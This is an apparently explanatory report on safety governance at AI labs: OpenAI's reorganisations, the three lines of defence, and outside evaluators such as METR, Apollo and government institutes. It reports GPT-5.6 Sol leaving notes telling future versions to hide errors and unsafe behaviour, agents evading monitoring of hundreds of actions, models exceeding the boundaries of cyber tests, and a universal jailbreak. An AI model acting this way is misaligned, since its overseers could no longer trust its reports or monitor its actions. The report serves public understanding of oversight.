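Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he is neither a data scientist nor a programmer, and that his job was to explain the technical teams' work to outsiders. His testimony is therefore better evidence of how hurriedly OpenAI prepared its launches than of whether a particular safeguard works. Some readers were suspicious of his motives. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 quotes people who wanted anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they owned and had sold. Those disclosures would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether OpenAI has enough backups.

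Robinson doesn't blame bad leaders. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes him as writing, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices." If he is right that OpenAI has little redundancy in its checks, it depends heavily on those people's choices, and changing the person in charge could matter a great deal. It would matter less in an organisation with several independent checks.

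### Does turnover weaken review?

The departures from OpenAI could be a symptom of commercial pressure that was already weakening its reviews, rather than the cause of the weakening. Leike left after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Similarly, Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that Robinson called the company's pace "frenetic" and said it kept publishing warnings but went on training and deploying the dangerous models it was warning about.

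Complaints about pressure have come from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. When Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). If pressure both drives people out and shortens testing, reviews would get worse even if a company persuaded its head of testing to stay.

These statements come from people who chose to explain publicly why they left. People who leave for family reasons or more money rarely publish an essay about it, so pressure is probably a less common cause than these statements suggest. Infobae counts at least 14 senior people who left OpenAI in 2026, including people responsible for operations and products. Disagreement about safety may explain some of those exits, but probably not all.

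A new leader may also be stricter than the old one. Someone who did not approve the previous models does not have to defend those approvals, and may be more willing to call a familiar weakness unacceptable. But an interim leader who hopes to keep the job has a reason to avoid upsetting executives. Both considerations could have applied to Saachi Jain, who became interim head of Safety Systems in July 2026.

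OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after Jain took over. The decision is some evidence against the claim that turnover always weakens review, but it doesn't prove that new leaders are stricter. The Hugging Face attack became public in the same month that OpenAI changed its safety head, and the company tightened its security and monitoring before it decided about GPT-6.1. After those events, Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, might have made the same recommendation.

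The models were different too. GPT-6.1's faults were easier to recognise than GPT-6 Astra's. Jain was in charge of safety both when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and when it did not release GPT-6.1 a few weeks later.

### Data that would separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need dated records of what the testers found, what they recommended and what executives decided. The records would have to begin well before the leader left, because the explanations predict different patterns:

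| Explanation | Before the leader leaves | After the leader leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the leader weakens review | Little change | Testers miss more problems or report them less clearly |
| Commercial pressure causes both | Testing time is already falling, or executives reject more advice | The decline continues under any leader |
| The new leader is stricter | Little change | The team recommends more delays for similar findings |

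Leadership changes unrelated to a dispute would be especially informative. If reviews get worse after a leader goes on parental leave, commercial pressure is a less likely explanation than if the leader had resigned in anger. Researchers would still have to check that the company didn't change its launch schedule or its tests at the same time.

A lab could test strictness more directly by removing the names and dates from the evidence on ten old models, giving the same files to the departing leader and the successor, and asking each what they would recommend. If the successor recommended delay for seven models and the departing leader for three, differences between the models could not explain the gap. The departing leader might recognise some of the cases, so the lab should also include invented ones.

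Measuring a new leader's effect from release decisions alone would take far too long. In the model above, the new leader reduced the chance of stopping a dangerous release from 50% to 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 105 dangerous release candidates under each leader. At one release every two months, a lab would take 35 years to produce all 210 candidates, even if all of them were dangerous.

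The researcher could get an answer much sooner from records of individual findings. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of findings reported clearly would take only about 39 independent findings under each leader, and testers may make several findings about each model. Outside experts who didn't know who was in charge at the time could compare each original result with the summary executives received and judge whether the summary was clear. The labs already have many of the necessary documents, but they would have to let someone compare them.

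## Should safety reviewers report to the people who build the models?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also helps run its research. Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, the interim head of Safety Systems, began reporting to her. The Wired reporter Zeff learned of the change from a memo that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, sent to staff.

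Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he added that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If reviewers need three weeks and start only when a model is finished, the review takes up about 12% of a six-month release cycle but 38% of an eight-week one. A company on the shorter cycle will want them to start earlier, which means working alongside the people who train the model. However, short cycles also make it easier to hold a model back, because customers who miss one release don't wait long for the next.

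OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week and said the model showed worrying forms of misalignment compared with earlier models. Developers mostly have to correct such faults through training, which is a reason for safety staff to work closely with the people who train the models. But an executive with a release to deliver might be tempted to play down such a finding.

This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Axios relayed a later Wired report that the teams working on the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the Hugging Face attack came to light.

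The memo, as Zeff reports it, did not change the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive's authority over releases. But whoever runs the safety teams can usually influence who gets hired and promoted, and how much computing power and time each test gets. An executive could therefore weaken a review without overruling anyone.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Five weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Other journalists repeated the story, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "strong research leaders" for each of the three kinds of severe risk it tracks, all reporting to Jain.

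In both accounts, the work continues and different senior people lead the biological and cyber parts of it. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The dispute is over whether several leaders under one head of safety still make up a Preparedness team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and OpenAI has not published an organisation chart that would settle the question.

We learn little from Jain's position above these leaders, because Preparedness was already part of Safety Systems in December 2025. It matters more whether anyone between Jain and the subject leaders still works full-time on severe risks as a whole. In August, the press reported that Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, was moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and OpenAI did not name a replacement in its statement.

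Someone needs to compare findings across subjects because risks can combine. Suppose the biology lead finds a model slightly below the High threshold, partly because it lacks some unpublished knowledge. The cyber lead finds that the same model is good at breaking into computers, including those where laboratories keep unpublished results. Both reports are accurate, but the findings are more worrying together because the model could help someone steal the knowledge it lacks. Jain could notice this but also has to run the rest of Safety Systems.

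OpenAI presents the change as a deeper integration of safety into development, according to the Israeli technology site CTech. Mark Chen had made essentially the same case for the July reorganisation.

### The case for integration

The best argument for putting reviewers and builders under one executive is that reviewers can influence training early. A reviewer who sees the plan for a training run can object to a grader that would punish the model for writing down its bad intentions. After training, the reviewer can still report that the model's reasoning reveals little, but the team would have to repeat weeks of training to fix the problem.

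Safety researchers who advise on a model's training early on later have to judge their own advice. Suppose a researcher approves a set of practice environments in May, and tests in August suggest that the model learned from them to recognise evaluations. The researcher has to admit a mistake to report this clearly. Accountants call this a self-review threat and don't usually let a firm audit books it helped to prepare. A lab can have different people advise and review, but if they have the same boss, the person who approved the plan will also receive the criticism of it.

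Integration should also give reviewers better access to training logs, intermediate checkpoints and the people who understand them, but a lab can grant much of this without changing who reports to whom. For example, METR does not report to anyone at OpenAI, yet it received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model for testing. Formal access still misses some things, such as an engineer's remark over lunch that a run behaved strangely, which nobody would think to include in a package for outsiders. This is a good reason for reviewers to sit near the builders and attend their meetings, but they can do both while reporting to someone else.

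Repairs should be quicker too. If Glaese controls both groups, she can move engineers from a new feature to a safety problem the same day, while a separate head of safety would have to negotiate for them. But the quickest repair may only teach the model to hide its misbehaviour from monitors. An executive responsible for both research and safety can report fewer flags as progress whether the model has improved or only learned to hide its misbehaviour, so it helps to have someone with no stake in the number of flags check which happened.

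### The case for separation

Reviewers who report to research may come to share its deadlines. After leaving OpenAI, David Robinson described its culture as one of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If a manager's success depends on shipping a model in September, a subordinate who asks for three more weeks of tests creates a problem for that manager.

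Yet OpenAI's research leaders have slowed their own work. thezvi quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, announcing that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that he expected confidence in safety "to increasingly set the pace of AI development". The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after placing safety under Glaese. These decisions are evidence against the claim that researchers always put speed first.

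They are weaker evidence about ordinary releases, because both followed the Hugging Face attack. Who manages the reviewers probably matters more when the evidence is ambiguous and nobody outside is paying attention.

Separation can also fail. The Superalignment team had its own leaders, but by Jan Leike's account it still ran short of computing power. A separate safety team that relies on researchers for computers and checkpoints may be the last to get them.

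It is harder for goodwill to make up for the lack of a separate route to the board. Suppose the biology lead wants three more weeks to test a model that Glaese has promised to the product team. The lead raises this with Jain, who raises it with Glaese, and Glaese decides that the existing tests are enough. The Capabilities Report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group without the extra tests. The group could ask for them, but only if someone mentions that they are missing. Nobody has reported such a case at OpenAI, but the example shows that a board committee may never hear of a disagreement if the only way to reach it is through one of the people involved.

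One objection is that directors work part-time and can't settle technical arguments. If they heard about every disputed test, they would either defer to management or slowly redo its work. An employee may also hesitate to go over a manager's head, even if the rules allow it. Companies partly solve both problems in finance, where the board's audit committee routinely meets the chief auditor without executives present. Because these meetings are routine, the auditor doesn't have to make an accusation to get one and can bring only the disputes that matter.

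### The three lines of defence

Banks and other companies have long had to decide how close risk staff should be to the business. Many divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement called the "three lines of defence". In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed applying it to AI companies.

The first line consists of the people who do the risky work and manage its risks day to day. The second line has specialists who set standards, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. Both answer to management. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board. Applied to the teams in a frontier lab, the model might look like this:

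| Line | Job | Who would do it in a lab | Who would receive its reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build the model and control its risks | Pre-training, post-training and product teams, and staff who build refusals and classifiers | Research and product executives |
| Second | Set tests and thresholds, and challenge the first line | Capability and alignment evaluators, and a group such as the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a risk executive |
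| Third | Check that the first two lines do what they claim | A small internal audit team | A board committee |

OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation spans the first and second lines. Some safety staff train models to refuse dangerous requests or build classifiers around the models. They belong to the first line despite having "safety" in their job titles, and there is little reason to keep them away from research. Others measure dangerous capabilities and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. They belong to the second line, but the July reorganisation put them under an executive whose research duties are in the first.

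A second line normally reports to management, so this doesn't by itself break the three lines model. A bank's chief risk officer reports to the chief executive too, but would not usually report to the head of trading.

Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues for the third line. Internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than executives do, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. They would mostly check whether people followed the procedures the company had described to its board, and would not need to repeat the evaluators' tests.

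A small team can do a lot of this by sampling. Suppose evaluators ran 200 tests on a model and cut 20 of them short to meet a deadline without saying so. If auditors pick 30 tests at random and compare the records with the plan, they have about a 97% chance of finding at least one shortened test. They don't need to know biology or hacking to notice that a test planned for ten hours ended after two.

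Auditors might also have noticed the gap in monitoring that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who compared a list of the models in training with a list of the models being monitored would have seen that they didn't match. If company policy let researchers decide whether to monitor a model, the auditor could have told the board that the policy depended on researchers' guesses about an untested model.

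The problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been harder for an auditor to catch. No test for flattery existed, so an auditor who only compared the records with the procedure would have found little wrong. A better auditor might have asked why the decision process didn't formally consider the testers' unease, but that takes judgement about AI as well as skill in auditing.

Schuett acknowledges that auditing adds friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. He also concedes that there is little good evidence on whether the three lines of defence reduce risk in the industries that already use them. Banks had risk departments and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still took disastrous risks.

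### Columbia and the 737 MAX

Investigators of two disasters examined whether safety staff were independent enough. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests.

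In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. It found that the safety offices supporting the shuttle depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, which "hampers their status as independent advisors". Safety representatives attended the important meetings during the flight but did not raise independent questions. The board recommended a technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

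The same report also gives a reason to be cautious about complete separation. The board found that NASA had separated system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, and that the safety engineers had too little power to influence the shuttle's design. The board wanted technically strong reviewers who understood the shuttle in detail but weren't funded by its managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation in September 2020.

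Much of that report concerns "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who checked parts of the aircraft on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee staff found that this arrangement created "inherent conflicts of interest" and had jeopardised passengers' safety. Several times, representatives failed to give the FAA important information. Some raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

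| | Columbia | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the checking | NASA safety offices | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
| What made them dependent | Funding from the shuttle programme | Employment by the company they were checking |
| What went wrong | Safety staff did not challenge managers' conclusions | Representatives did not pass some concerns to the regulator |

Boeing's representatives had the access that advocates of integration want. They worked inside the company, and some of them understood the problems. But Boeing's managers did not pass the information on, so the representatives' closeness to the engineers did not protect passengers. NASA's safety staff also had access to the meetings. In both cases, a better way to raise objections and less dependence on the programme under review might have helped more than moving the reviewers closer.

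The comparison with AI labs fails partly because Boeing's representatives had a legal role acting for a regulator that had to certify the aircraft. A safety reviewer at an AI lab usually acts only for the company and has no comparable authority to which they must report concerns. The effect of outside evaluators and new laws is a separate question.

NASA and Boeing could also write detailed technical requirements, and an independent authority could insist that nobody waive one without its consent. AI developers don't yet have many requirements like these, so even a fully independent reviewer would have less to enforce.

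Models also change faster than aircraft. Engineers can compare a finished wing with the approved design, but a training team may produce a new checkpoint every few days, each with slightly different behaviour. Reviewers who are too removed from the team will be testing an outdated model. This strengthens the argument for working closely with the builders, but it has little bearing on who should set the reviewers' budget.

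The two reports explain how dependence can suppress a warning, but they can't show how often it does, because investigators study organisations after a disaster. Some organisations with dependent safety staff never have a disaster, and nobody investigates them.

### Which powers to separate

A lab can put some of its safety staff inside research and others outside it. People who build safeguards can report to the research executive. Evaluators can work beside the training team every day, provided that the same executive can't cut their testing time, rewrite their findings or dismiss their leader without the board's agreement.

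OpenAI could start with a small change. The leaders for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement would send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee at the same time as to Jain and Glaese. The two executives could attach a reply but not alter the findings. Jain could still ask for more tests, and Glaese could still argue that the evaluators were too cautious.

This would take time and sometimes give directors a dispute they were poorly equipped to judge. It also wouldn't help if evaluators softened their findings before writing them down, as people often do when they know what their manager hopes to hear. The board would therefore need to control the evaluation leaders' pay and reappointment as well, or at least to approve any change to them. OpenAI's executives would lose some control over their own staff, which may be why companies find it easier to change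 who reports to whom than to give up these powers.

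## What do outside evaluators and laws add to a lab's own review?

Outside evaluators can find problems that a lab's own testers miss, and some can publish what they find without the lab's permission, but none of them can stop a release. Laws in Europe and some American states make developers report serious incidents and write down how they manage severe risks, but they mostly leave release decisions to the company.

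Outside checks should depend less on who runs a lab's safety team than internal checks do. One way to judge an outside check is to ask whether it would still work if the head of that team left the week before a release.

Government institutes run some outside tests of AI models, private evaluators run others under short contracts, and since 2026 a few embedded evaluators have worked inside labs with some of the access that employees have.

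| | Government institute | Short contract | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Checkpoints and release candidates that the lab supplies | Models, plus some code, training data, internal records and staff |
| Time | Up to 30 days under the US voluntary scheme | Often days or weeks (METR had Opus 5.5 for 10 business days) | Six weeks to four months in OpenAI's November pilots |
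| Right to publish | Varies, and some work is classified | Depends on the contract | Ranges from needing permission to publishing freely with some redactions |
| Power over release | No formal veto | None | None |

### Government tests

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It can also test models in classified settings, where its staff could use information about weapons that a lab's own testers may not be allowed to see.

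Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American labs now take part voluntarily, with OpenAI and Anthropic having renegotiated their existing agreements with CAISI. At the time of the report, Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing. Government testers can continue their work when a lab loses its safety leader, but they may also lose their own leader suddenly. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic.

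When Britain's AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. AISI had no power to insist on a second test, so whether it got one depended on OpenAI's staff. A new safety leader with a launch in five days might not have asked for one.

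### Did the US government approve GPT-5.6?

The US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, tested the model further and then stopped objecting. In July 2026, several news outlets reported that the government had cleared the model for release, but it had not issued a licence.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the scheme, a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up substantial machinery, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security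 Agency.

GPT-5.6 was ready before the scheme was. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

About 20 partners took part, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, but accounts differ on who chose them. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer. OpenAI said only, in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

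CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The official was right that the order requires no permission. Its third section states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the government keeps its powers under other laws, and it had just used some of them. In June, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Axios, the ban essentially forced the models off the market.

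OpenAI therefore had reason to worry about refusing. A source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. The request apparently had no legal force of its own, but the government had shown it could restrict a model by other means.

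The review may have improved the model or its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether any affected safety. OpenAI argued that this kind of review should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and businesses.

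Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* described the clearance as part of a new regulatory framework, but the White House did not finish its voluntary framework until 3 August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the tests or a start date. The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

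The government's request would have been just as hard to ignore if OpenAI's head of safety had resigned in June. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to satisfy the officials, or whether different officials would have asked for the same changes.

### Short contracts with private evaluators

OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, offensive hacking, long autonomous tasks and the planning of laboratory experiments. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final candidates. With both, testers can check whether a problem they found early is still there at launch.

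Outside evaluators still see only what the lab supplies. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, sabotage and scheming, which means secretly working towards goals the developers did not intend. Apollo compared the model with its recent predecessors and with pre-release checkpoints. Such a comparison can show that a model has become more deceptive but may not explain why, because the cause could be in training data or graders that the testers never see.

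Apollo's essay *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* argues that outsiders should examine the training itself, because a model that has learned to hide its mistakes by the end of training may have been more open about them halfway through. Its author is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely. Apollo would get more work if labs accepted the argument.

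More outside testing also creates more places where a test can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests.

If a lab's head of safety left a few days before release, an outside evaluator could still finish the tests and deliver a report, but the new head might not follow up on it. Publishing the report is the main protection against this, because customers and journalists can then ask the new head about a finding that the previous head would have pursued.

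### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried embedding on a small scale at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building, but they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, outside evaluators found within three weeks a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive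 information, which the evaluators could not then disclose independently.

Anthropic gave METR much stronger rights in October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

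Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, but those in the middle tier see less than METR does. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

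Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, who work for a regulator that can order the bank to change. Anthropic chose METR, whose main power is to publish its findings.

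That may be enough to help when a safety leader leaves. METR's staff would still have access to the earlier test records, and Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to colleagues. If a new leader dropped a test the previous leader had always required, METR would have a good chance of noticing and could report it publicly. It could do so before the release only if it wrote quickly and any dispute over redactions was short.

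### What Apollo agreed with OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers' intentions.
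2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI has reason to want the first claim checked, because it found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will be able to examine code, training data, and the model's reasoning and rewards, and to query intermediate checkpoints. If a model learned to hide errors because a grader rewarded it for looking successful, Apollo could find evidence of that in those records.

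The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If Apollo searches 300,000 independent records of internal use and finds no subversion, the upper bound on the true rate of subversion is about one in 100,000, provided the monitors catch every attempt. If they catch only one attempt in ten, the bound rises to one in 10,000. Apollo needs a good estimate of what the monitors miss before it can conclude much from a clean record.

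OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it was unable to assess.

Separate rules cover what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team stopped a test early, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the test records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report, but readers might not learn what was left out.

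OpenAI also picks which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Follow-up questions about confidential information must go through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If a safety leader with doubts about a model left during the four months, Apollo would have no automatic right to interview them, and might not be able to publish the doubts even if it heard them.

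The other three agreements cover different work:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitors, still needed an agreed scope in November.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training are good enough. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal.
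- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers fix problems.

OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, that would cover how test results affect release decisions. None of the other three agreements covers this. If the assessment goes ahead and Transluce can publish enough of it, outsiders could learn whether OpenAI's executives usually follow the evidence they receive.

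### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. thezvi welcomes the November agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that the agreements fall well short of the promise. The engagements are brief, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

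Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow". OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October think that the company has retreated from Altman's promise and that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They are in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

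OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says assessors will get "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, under rules it designed to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. According to ITPro, OpenAI plans further embedded engagements and says the current ones support its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that the accord asks for less than Altman had promised two weeks earlier and that OpenAI's announcement did not mention his pledge.

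Security is a fair reason for some of these limits, since an evaluator who works with several labs could carry secrets between them. It is a weaker reason for limits this tight, because Anthropic has similar secrets and gave METR much broader access. Apollo argued in a post of 1 October, listed in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify claims about scheming. Four months of access to selected models is deep in places but not persistent.

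On the evidence so far, OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators access but has not yet kept Altman's promise. It still lacks an outside check on its own procedures. That check would be the most useful one after a sudden departure, because it would show whether the remaining staff ran every test the company had promised.

### Who must be responsible under the law?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply. Signatories must divide responsibility for risk among their board, executives and operating teams, and give each enough resources.

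The Code also bears on whether safety staff should report to research. A signatory can show that it has allocated responsibility properly by, among other things, giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not run research or product development. Since July, one OpenAI vice-president has been responsible for both research and safety. This isn't necessarily a breach, because OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else, and the Code allows other ways to comply.

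If the responsible executive left, the company would still have the duty and would have to assign it to someone else. The Code doesn't require the company to delay a release until the successor has learned the job.

### Frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks.

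| | Who receives the framework | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The public | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

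For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The American fines would hardly affect its finances, although a public finding that a lab broke its own safety rules could drive customers away.

A published framework helps a new safety leader because the company has to follow the written procedure whoever is in charge. But the company can also change the procedure, and SB 53 allows it 30 days to publish a significant change and the reasons for it. A company could therefore weaken a requirement on Monday, release a model on Friday and explain the change three weeks later. The law also leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, and a new safety leader can't hold executives to much if the framework only promises "appropriate" tests.

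Incident reports don't depend on one leader either, provided that someone recognises the incident and tells the lawyers. They usually arrive too late to affect the release that caused the harm, but they can affect the next one. European regulators can respond more forcefully than American ones. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk, whereas under SB 53 California's attorney general can seek only fines.

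### Protection for staff who report risks

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also can't use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to directors and officers at least quarterly.

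The law's protection may not cover a post-training engineer who notices that testers cut an evaluation short, because the engineer may not count as someone who manages safety risks. It also doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who speaks frankly to METR or Apollo has to rely on company permission or other legal protections.

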